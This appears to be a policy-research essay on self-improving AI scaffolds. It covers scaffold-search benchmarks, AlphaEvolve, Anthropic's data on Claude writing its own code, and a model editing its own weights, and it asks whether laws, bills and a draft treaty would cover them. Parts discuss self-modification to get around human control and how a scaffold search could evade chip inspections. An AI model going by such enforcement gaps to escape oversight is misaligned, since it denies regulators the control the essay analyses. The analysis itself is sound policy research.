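| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 33.3 → 45.6 | 48.0 → 56.7 | 50.0 → 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0 → 85.6 | 64.0 → 73.3 | 64.0 → 69.3 |
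| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7 → 83.3 | 70.0 → 78.0 | 72.0 → 78.0 |

On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek gained twice as many points as Qwen, although Qwen started much lower and had more room to improve. DeepSeek also gained more in this study with the Darwin Gödel Machine (27 points against 17) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (28 against 15). On the other two benchmarks, however, Qwen gained more from the evaluation-free search, with an average of 10.0 points against DeepSeek's 7.3. A weaker model may be worse at improving agents, but the evidence from these two models is mixed.

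The Opus result shows that a leading model can still improve a good human-built scaffold. The gain on SWE-bench Pro was 11.7 points, or seven tasks out of 60, from a single search. The study did not compare this result with plain retries, so extra computation on each task could explain part of the gain.

A scaffold produced by one model can also be used by another. When Ren and colleagues gave Qwen the scaffolds that DeepSeek had produced with each of the three systems, the one from the evaluation-free search did best on all three benchmarks. Someone with access only to a weak model may therefore still be able to use a scaffold that a stronger model wrote, which matters for judging what a frozen model can do.

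The design of the improvement procedure seems to matter less than the model running it, at least in one comparison. *HarnessX* normally uses four separate stages to analyse failures, plan changes, write code and criticise the result. A simpler version gave the whole job to a single session with the same model, Opus 4.6. The scaffolds they produced scored 87.4 and 86.4 percent on GAIA, a difference of one task. Measuring the effect of the proposer's strength directly would have required repeating the search with a weaker proposer and the same executing model.

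### Changing the weights as well

Letting the search change the model's weights too shows what gains a fixed model misses. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Hexo Labs, reports doing this on three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised the scaffold, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b attempted the tasks. When progress stalled, the system switched to reinforcement learning, which adjusted a small set of weights added to gpt-oss-120b to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

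The first task was to assign each Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges. The second was to write a program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures, and faster programs scored higher. The third was to recover missing values in measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Starting scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes |
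|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Program speed | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Scaffold changes account for 64 percent of the total gain on criminal charges, 80 percent on gene activity and only 1 percent on program speed. On the speed task, scaffold changes cut the running time from about 14,300 to 12,483 microseconds, and training then cut it to 1,017. *HarnessX* reports a smaller benefit from combining the two. Training a model on the records of its scaffold search added 4.7 points to the result from scaffold changes alone.

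Hebbar and colleagues do not give the two approaches a matched budget, because the combined version continues from the best scaffold and uses additional computation. They also do not include a version that trains the model with the original scaffold. On the legal task, the training ran the model's programs on the test cases, so the final 70.1 percent is not a held-out result. The gain from the scaffold alone is also hard to interpret on this task, because the language model stayed frozen but the new scaffold trained a conventional text classifier on the example cases.

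The preprint's own results on gene activity do not support its claim that training gives the model knowledge that no prompt or scaffold can supply. After the first round of training, the model added two lines of code that rounded the estimates to whole numbers and removed negative values, which makes sense because the data are counts. The earlier scaffold search had never tried this improvement, but a prompt or a scaffold could easily contain the same two lines. It is quite possible that a stronger proposer would have found them with the weights frozen.

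## Observations of self-editing and AI-built software in real use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and could hold the model fixed. Companies that use AI agents for everyday work usually do neither, so their figures are harder to interpret. But researchers can learn things from those figures that they can't learn from a benchmark, such as whether code from a fixed model speeds up the training of later models.

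### Changes within a working session

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a paper by researchers at OnCorps, also examines how the company's developers worked with Claude. Developers save their work in batches called commits. The researchers counted the lines added and deleted in each of 1,211 AI-assisted commits. They treated a run of these commits less than four hours apart as one session, which gave them 401 sessions.

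Later commits in a session tended to be smaller, typically changing about half as many lines as earlier ones. The median ratio of late to early changes was 0.49, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.40 to 0.79. About half of the sessions had only one commit, so they could not show a trend. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the commits in the longer sessions, so a few unusually large commits do not explain it.

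This pattern also appears when people work without AI. The researchers examined 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, about three years before the company's first recorded AI-assisted commit. They fitted a curve in which each commit is a constant multiple of the previous one's size. The multiple was 0.77 for the AI-assisted sessions and 0.86 for the earlier ones, with overlapping margins of error. Developers often write most of a change first and then correct the details, whether or not they use AI. The decline in the AI-assisted sessions might reflect this habit or an agent approaching a ceiling set by its fixed model, but its cause remains unknown.

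The number of changed lines is also a weak measure of progress. A one-line fix can matter more than a thousand new lines, and commits may shrink because the work is nearly finished. The agents were editing the company's software, not their own scaffolds, so the study is only indirect evidence about self-editing.

The researchers also checked whether the model made a difference. They divided each session's net lines added by its total lines changed, so a session that adds 100 lines and deletes 20 scores 80/120, or 0.67. If stronger models write code that needs less reworking, their sessions should score higher, but Claude Opus and the weaker Claude Sonnet both averaged about 0.55. The researchers had found a large difference between Sonnet and the still weaker Haiku on benchmark tasks, so this measure probably misses much of what makes a model better. Developers also chose the model themselves,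 and often used Opus for planning and Sonnet for carrying out the plan.

### AlphaEvolve

A system at Google provides much better evidence that code from a fixed model can have lasting effects. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe an agent from Google DeepMind that improves programs by evolutionary search. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. The system then repeats these steps:

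1. It takes an earlier version from a database, together with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system applies the changes and scores the new version, starting with quick tests so that it can drop poor versions early.
4. It stores promising versions in the database.

In 2025 the system used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones. The search did not change either model's weights.

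Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps earlier versions, but it mostly rewrites other programs, not itself. Its one self-editing feature lets the model suggest instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a second database alongside the programs. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the results got worse. So a system that Google uses in practice can revise a small part of its own scaffold, although this test does not show how much the feature contributed to the engineering results.

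Those results cover several parts of Google's computing systems:

| Program or design | Reported result | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | In use across all data centres |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | In use |
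| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip | Removes unnecessary bits | Part of an upcoming chip |
| Attention code for running a transformer model | 32% faster | Checked by human experts |

The scheduling rule is short enough to explain in full. Let *c* and *m* be the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use. The score of that machine is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

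and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other goals. The two fractions add up to least when *c* and *m* are equal. If a job would take half of each resource, the score is −3. If it would take 80 percent of the processor capacity and 20 percent of the memory, the score is −5.25, because the job would leave memory that later jobs might have no processor capacity to use. An engineer can read and check a rule like this, which is one reason Google preferred it to a rule learned by a neural network.

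The figures for scheduling and training are Google's own, but the tests behind them were good. For the matrix multiplication code, the search used half the collected input sizes, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. They tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation. The circuit is a weaker example because standard design software independently found the same improvement.

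### How a fixed model feeds the next training run

In its public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind counts the models underlying the system among those whose training became more efficient. The loop is indirect. A Gemini model with fixed weights helps find faster code, Google uses that code to train a later Gemini model, and AlphaEvolve can then run on the later model. The search itself trains no language model, but its results can contribute to the next training run. The weights change only when people decide to train a new model.

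The saving was small because the improved code accounts for only a small part of training. If a component takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new total is

$$1 - p + \frac{p}{s}$$

times the old one. This is known as Amdahl's law. With *s* = 1.23 and a total of 0.99, *p* comes to about 5 percent. Even if AlphaEvolve had made this code infinitely fast, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5 percent. Further savings have to come from other parts of the process, each of which needs its own automatic test.

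The loop would accelerate on its own only if each saving led to a larger one. A stronger model does help AlphaEvolve, since its search for matrix multiplication methods went worse with only a small model. But cutting training time by 1 percent probably makes the next model only very slightly better, and nothing suggests that this would let AlphaEvolve find a saving of more than 1 percent. If every new generation found another 1 percent, ten generations would cut training time by just under 10 percent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes on the order of months.

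The engineering time saved may matter more than the 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the work of tuning this code from several months to days, though the announcement puts the earlier effort at weeks. If engineers would eventually have found a similar improvement themselves, AlphaEvolve's main benefit was finding it sooner and freeing them for other work.

Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing caches, work that had taken people months. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The largest training gains in the update come from customers. Schrödinger, which makes software for simulating molecules, trained its models of the forces between atoms about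 four times as fast, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. A possible reason Gemini's gain was only 1 percent is that Google had already tuned its training code more thoroughly. With scaffolds, too, the largest gains often came from crude starting points.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own work

AlphaEvolve works on one well-defined program at a time. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, covers the company's own AI development more broadly. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

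Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Work that doesn't speed up also limits the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the engineer gets through only about 1.8 times as much work. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human code review becoming a bottleneck.

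Staff estimates are higher. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

None of this isolates the effect of the scaffold, because the model weights and the tools changed together. Output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. The ability to run code depends partly on the scaffold, but Anthropic also released several new models during these years.

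Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model, without changing what the code does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison between models is fair, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. In Gemini's heavily tuned training code, even a 23 percent improvement to one component, found by AlphaEvolve, was worth deploying.

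### From running experiments to choosing them

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can decide what to try in research, beyond making given code faster. In one project, Claude agents designed their own experiments on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week.

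The budgets were far from equal, since the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation, while two people working a 40-hour week would put in 80 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, the agents had to propose and test ideas, which is closer to research than rewriting a single program for speed.

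A second test used 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher took an unproductive direction. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, also given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

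These percentages favour the models because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The first set shows progress between models, but neither set shows how often Claude would choose better than a researcher over a whole project. The judge was also a Claude model, which could bias the results.

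An evaluation from outside the major American AI companies found more modest results. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Meituan, gave seven leading models 36 tasks in AI research and development. Each task began with a working but deliberately poor program, which the agent had two to twelve hours to improve. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 but not Mythos Preview. Because the tasks came from a benchmark, the evaluation is a check on the companies' claims rather than another observation of everyday use.

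The agents usually produced working code, but mostly by adapting or combining known techniques. In a review assisted by language models, only three of the 252 best solutions, one from each model on each task, counted as new approaches. The agents scored lowest on code for graphics processors, the kind of low-level optimisation that Google used AlphaEvolve for. On model-development tasks, nearly all of their changes ran correctly, but they had more trouble keeping their progress.

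Li and colleagues also tested letting an agent carry experience from one task to another, which is a simple way for an agent to change its own scaffold. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. A company that lets its agents carry over experience would therefore have to check whether it helps.

The lack of new methods limits what these agents can do as researchers, but they can still make AI development cheaper. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training only changed how the code divides a large multiplication into smaller pieces, a familiar engineering problem. Companies have many such problems, and an agent can work on any that someone can write a reliable automatic test for.

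## What laws and proposed bans say, applied to these systems

Most rules for advanced AI apply when someone trains a model with a very large amount of computation. Others depend on what a system can do, and a few mention self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a useful test case for all three kinds. Its SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The research team used Anthropic's and OpenAI's language models through a paid interface and never had the weights, so it could not have changed them. A rule that covered this run might place duties on the companies that trained the models, the team that used them, or both.

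### Why regulators count training computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

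Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for such limits in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before training begins, while a regulator still has time to act. The owner of the data centre can check the amount without learning how the model works. And because computation is expensive, small companies fall below the threshold. One NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 of them a year at full speed.

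Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold on training computation hard to evade, because a company that uses less computation normally gets a weaker model. Scaffolds weaken this argument, since a company can recover some of the lost performance by improving the code around the model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The range comes partly from the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, which are now dated.

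Heim and Koessler would count only the computation used in the main training run, because research on how performance grows with computation concerns that run. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model by training it further, also usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. Many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and a regulator would struggle to keep remeasuring it.

These are good practical reasons, but they also show why such a rule takes almost no account of a scaffold, which can raise performance considerably while adding almost nothing to the operation count. A legislator could allow for this by lowering the threshold. It would have to be 5 × 10²⁴ operations to cover every model that a twentyfold enhancement could bring up to the level of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler instead treat the threshold as a first filter and would use evaluations of each model to help decide which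 safeguards it needs.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine even if it counted the computation used to run models. If the whole $22,000 had been spent on text at $3 per million tokens (words or parts of words), it would have bought about 7.3 billion tokens. A model with 200 billion weights performs roughly 400 billion operations per token, for a total of about 3 × 10²¹. Anthropic has not published its model's size, but even if this estimate were ten times too low, the run would have used less than a thousandth of the threshold.

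### Later modifications in the EU's Act and a US draft

The EU's AI Act counts computation beyond the main training run toward its threshold. Recital 111, which guides how to interpret the threshold, includes the computation for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which does not itself change any weights.

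The words "prior to deployment" still exclude the Darwin Gödel Machine, because Anthropic had already released Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the search began. The search also improved the agent around the model without changing the model. Whether the search changed the model would matter more if a company ran it before releasing a model and then sold the model and scaffold together. Heim and Koessler note that there is no common distinction between a "model" and a "system". They count the weights and source code as the model, and calls to other models or services as part of the system. By that definition, a scaffold belongs mostly to the system, and improving it would not add to the model's count.

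Under the Act, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The research team provided no model, so none of these duties would have applied to it.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dated 2 June 2026, comes closer to covering scaffolds. It defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights" behind a mathematical function, so a scaffold is not itself a model. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" by the model's developer.

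The draft defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as "adding a new feature", if the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition does not depend on weights, so a self-editing scaffold could well qualify. If Anthropic added one to a product built on a frontier model, the computation for that change would count towards the total, and the company would have reason to assess the risk again.

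The same change by an outside team would not count. The definition covers only modifications by "the developer of such model". A "frontier developer" must have trained or started to train a frontier model, and it and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in combined revenue in the previous year. A team that rents a model does not meet the training requirement, however much it improves the agent.

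### A draft treaty that also restricts research

The strictest text here is a full treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. People could still use current models, including the many that were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

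The limits are low partly because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, training with 10²⁴ operations would produce the capability that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They therefore think a limit on training is not enough without restrictions on research.

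The training limits would not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and it defines parameters as values inside a neural network. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a search method, but it searches over code rather than those values. A separate definition, of the methods used to create frontier models, explicitly excludes methods such as prompting that do not change a trained model's parameters. A Darwin Gödel Machine run would probably also pass the proposed inspections of AI chips, which are meant to distinguish training new models from using existing ones.

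The research restrictions are less clear. They apply to research that would "materially advance toward ASI", where ASI (artificial superintelligence) means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The examples include better methods for training general-purpose systems and ways to train them outside monitored facilities. Rewriting a scaffold does not fit either example. In their commentary, however, Scher and colleagues say the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable, including advances in the algorithms used to run a trained model. A search for better scaffolds fits that description.

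Research on specific applications would remain legal, and a team might argue that repairing software is one. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers present it as a general method for self-improvement, so the exemption fits it poorly. An international technical body would decide where the boundary lies, so the outcome for the test case would depend more on that body's judgement than on the treaty's wording. In an emergency, its director-general could move the boundary immediately for thirty days, but keeping the change longer would require approval from the council led by the United States and China.

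The treaty would require each government to prevent prohibited research in its territory and penalise those who do it. Governments would also have to refrain from assisting such research, including by hosting it or providing controlled tools. A team that rents a model may work in one country while the model runs in another. If the technical body prohibited scaffold search, both countries would have a duty to act.

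Scher and colleagues designed the treaty for models that cannot yet do much AI research. They wrote that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that everyday use would bring superintelligence much closer. If a model could automate much of AI development, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's 2026 measurements make it less certain that the treaty's assumption about current models still holds.

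### Capability and self-modification in US bills

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to a summary on Congress Docket, a website about legislation, the bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, performance beyond human level across many domains, and the potential to modify itself to get around human control.

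The Darwin Gödel Machine would not count as superintelligence under this bill. It modifies itself, but self-modification is only part of the definition. Its best agent solved only half of a set of programming tasks, and the researchers supervised its code as it ran.

The bill's definition of a developer might matter more, because it includes people who modify a covered system. A research team that built a new scaffold around a large enough model could therefore have duties even if it trained nothing. It is unclear whether this applies to the test case. Anthropic has not published how much computation it used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the definition also refers to commerce, which might exclude a purely academic project. Only sending requests to a model also might not count as modifying the system that contains it.

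According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would require the energy secretary to report a testing program's findings to Congress, including any ability of systems to copy themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes modified copies of its agents in every round, but it copies only the scaffold, and each copy still depends on the same rented models. Testers would have to decide whether that counts as self-replication.

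A more recent proposal does not make training a condition of its ban. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The ban would cover any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems capable of disempowering humanity.

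The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were far below this level, so the ban would not have applied to them. But the words "can easily be modified" make scaffolds relevant to whether the ban covers a model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten scaffold scored about three times as high as the starting one. A company could not show that its model was below the limit by testing it with a poor scaffold. The summary does not define "easily", but two weeks and $22,000 would be a minor effort for most companies.

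The ban would apply to anyone who develops or deploys such a system, so both the company that trained the model and a team that improved the scaffold could be liable. Although the rule's boundary is uncertain, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Matching humans across a broad range of tasks is less than most people mean by superintelligence. Axios reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the ban could cover a product already on sale, whether or not that product can edit itself.

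Sanders and Casar also propose to pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has set rules. The summary does not define this phrase either. The phrase could refer only to training large models or also include searching for better scaffolds.

### The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine

| Text | Main condition | Does it cover the run? | Decisive wording | Who would be responsible |
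|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | No | "prior to deployment" | The provider of the model |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications | No | "the developer of such model" | The company that trained the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Possibly | The definition of a developer includes those who modify a system | The research team and the company |
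| Draft treaty, training limits | Training above 10²², 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations | No | "optimizes an AI's parameters" | The government with jurisdiction |
| Draft treaty, research restrictions | Progress towards superintelligence | Possibly | "materially advance toward ASI" | The government, which would penalise the team |
| Sanders–Casar proposal, ban | Human-level ability across many tasks | No, with the models of 2024 | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | Anyone who develops or deploys the system |

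None of these texts clearly covers the run. Those that might cover it would do so through a broad word such as "modify" or "advance", not through a mention of self-improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* finds the same gap in published safety frameworks.

A law could instead name self-improvement directly, but it would have to define it. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) defines "recursive self-design" as changes to an agent's scaffold, tools, prompts, tests or code that shape how the agent will behave, provided later rounds can build on the versions the system keeps. The definition doesn't require changes to the model's weights. The paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as the closest match, and also includes the Gödel Agent and, in a narrower sense, STOP.

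This definition would have caught the test case, but it could miss other forms of recursive improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvement can also run through a research organisation that combines people, AI agents and automatic tests. AlphaEvolve, for example, speeds up the training of the next Gemini model while rewriting at most a small part of itself. A definition broad enough to cover that loop would also cover many ordinary software companies, which use their own tools to build better tools. The paper suggests specifying how much people are involved and at which points, and a workable law would probably have to do the same.

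### Ordinary prompt tuning

A rule can also cover too much. Suppose a shop uses an agent built on a rented model to answer customers' questions. An employee tests the agent's instructions on 50 old conversations, asks the model to suggest better wording, and keeps whichever version does best. After a few rounds, the agent gives better answers. This is a small scaffold search, and few people would want the law to ban it.

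The EU's threshold and the treaty's training limits would not cover the shop or the Darwin Gödel Machine. The House draft would not cover the shop either, because the shop has trained no frontier model. Even if the model's developer changed a prompt, the change would count as a substantial modification only if it was significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Routine changes would not meet that condition, but some changes to the scaffold could.

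The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of a developer is riskier for the shop. If the agent's instructions are part of the AI system, then rewriting them modifies the system, and the shop uses it for business. As more models pass 10²⁶ operations, a literal reading could make a very large number of companies developers. A court might well reject that reading, but the bill would be clearer if it stated how large a modification has to be to make a company a developer.

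The draft treaty's research restrictions would probably not affect the shop either, because they exempt work on specific applications. General research on prompting is a harder case. Step-by-step prompting, for example, improved one older model's mathematics scores as much as a large increase in training computation would have. If a technical body followed the commentary and restricted all research that makes models more capable, it would have to consider restricting discoveries like this one, which anyone can describe in a sentence and use on a rented model.

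The academic definition of recursive self-design would also cover much of what the shop does, because it includes changes to prompts and the shop starts each round from the best version so far. If the shop automated the process, it would differ from the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly in having a fixed improver. But a ban limited to systems that rewrite their own improver would exempt Meta Agent Search, which has a fixed improver and still produces new agents. The Sanders–Casar proposal would not apply to the shop unless its agent reached the prohibited level of ability, regardless of how the agent was improved.

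### Changing weights without training

A rule about training and a rule about weights can cover different things, though people often treat them as the same because developers normally change weights through training. The usual training algorithm, gradient descent, works out how each weight affects the error in the model's answers and adjusts the weight to reduce that error. But a program can also change weights directly. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a system called SelfWrite, in which a language model writes such programs for itself.

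They used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, and a collection of mathematics problems. Each generation has four steps:

1. The model answers 500 problems four times each and can read all its answers and reasoning.
2. In eight separate sessions, it examines its own weights and internal activity, then writes a program that makes a small change to the weights. It has no tool for calculating gradients.
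3. The computer tests each changed model on 500 other problems that the model cannot see.
4. If any change raises the score, the best one becomes permanent, and the changed model writes the next program.

One kind of change compares the average activity of a layer when the model answers wrongly with its activity when the model answers correctly. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction *d*:

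$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{a}_{\text{right}}}{\lVert \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{a}_{\text{right}} \rVert}, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\, d\, d^{\top} W$$

*W* is the table of weights that produces the layer's output, and *W*′ is the table after the change. With α = 1, the layer can no longer produce output in direction *d*. With α = 0.5, that part of its output shrinks by half, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. If the direction is linked to mistakes, the model should make fewer of them.

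The gains were small. Over five generations, the average score on the problems used for selection rose from 73.95 to 76.45 percent. On 500 held-out problems it rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li say every later generation found a further improvement, but the fifth added nothing. They give no margin of error for the held-out result and no comparison with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much the model's own analysis contributed. Still, the experiment shows a model can change its own weights, and possibly benefit, without gradient training.

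The opposite combination also exists. In the legal task that Hebbar and colleagues studied, the language model stayed frozen while its scaffold trained a separate text classifier. Training and changes to the language model's weights can therefore occur together, separately or not at all:

| Example | Does anything undergo training? | Do the language model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
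| SelfWrite | Not by gradient descent | Yes |
| Scaffold that trains a text classifier | Yes | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | No |

A rule that applied only to gradient training would not cover SelfWrite. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover it, because the treaty's definition of a training run includes "other search/learning methods", and SelfWrite tries eight changes to the weights and keeps the best. But the run would still be too small to need approval. Each generation requires up to 22,000 answers, including those for the held-out test, of at most 16,384 tokens each. At about 54 billion operations per token, five generations take roughly 10²⁰ operations, a hundredth of the level at which monitoring begins. By the same calculation, even a model with a trillion weights would stay below that level.

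The EU's wording would also cover SelfWrite if a provider used it before release, because SelfWrite is meant to enhance the model. The U.S. House draft is less clear. It defines a model weight as a number "adjusted through training" and a model as values that come from a machine learning process on training data. Someone could argue that values written by a program no longer fit these definitions. SelfWrite may also not count as a "substantial modification", because it is not fine-tuning in the usual sense and does not by itself change how anyone deploys the model.

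A rule that applied to any change in weights, by any method, would cover SelfWrite without these difficulties. It would still not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it would affect different people. The team in the test case could not have used SelfWrite on Claude because it never had Claude's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try SelfWrite, and Zhang and Li needed only one machine with eight graphics processors.

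## Whether a rule about weights is enough, and what else could be checked

Whether a weight-based rule is enough depends on its purpose. A government may want to keep AI systems from improving themselves beyond human control. Or it may just want to know what existing systems can do, and so need a safety test from six months ago to still describe the agents people use today. The results on scaffolds are fairly reassuring about runaway improvement, but they give good reason to doubt that old tests stay valid.

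### The case for relying on weights

If a frozen model limits how good any scaffold around it can be, a government that controls training also controls how capable every agent can become, without reading anyone's prompts. The experiments so far are consistent with such a limit. Scores often levelled off within a few dozen rounds, part of the gain on several benchmarks came from overfitting or extra attempts, and no study has shown improvements becoming steadily easier to make.

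The argument fails if the limit is too high, and nobody has measured it for any model. If an existing model could become dangerous with a good enough scaffold, controlling future training would come too late. The limit also rises when an agent can call stronger models, as the Gödel Agent did. A rule that covered every developer would partly deal with this, because it would also apply to whoever trains the stronger models.

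Overfitting weakens the case for regulating scaffolds, because a gain that vanishes on new tasks is not a gain in ability. Gains from retries can still matter, since an agent that breaks into a computer on its fifth attempt has still broken in, and it can confirm this without benchmark tests. But retries don't require self-editing, so limiting scaffold changes would not prevent them. The lack of acceleration is reassuring only about the risk of runaway improvement. A single gain as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3 could take a system past a safety limit even if no further gain followed.

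There is also a practical argument that inspectors could not enforce anything broader. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on inspections of AI chips, and a scaffold search would probably pass them because it only runs existing models. The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's takes very roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s running at a third of full speed could do in about a week. A team with an open-weight model could therefore run such a search on hardware that inspectors would not visit.

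This argument depends on chip use being the only evidence. But the company that hosts a rented model also receives every prompt, and Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the treaty's restrictions on research.

### The case against relying on weights alone

The main objection to a rule about weights is that agents can improve greatly without any training, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week search. A regulator who reviewed models only after training would have had no reason to review the model again.

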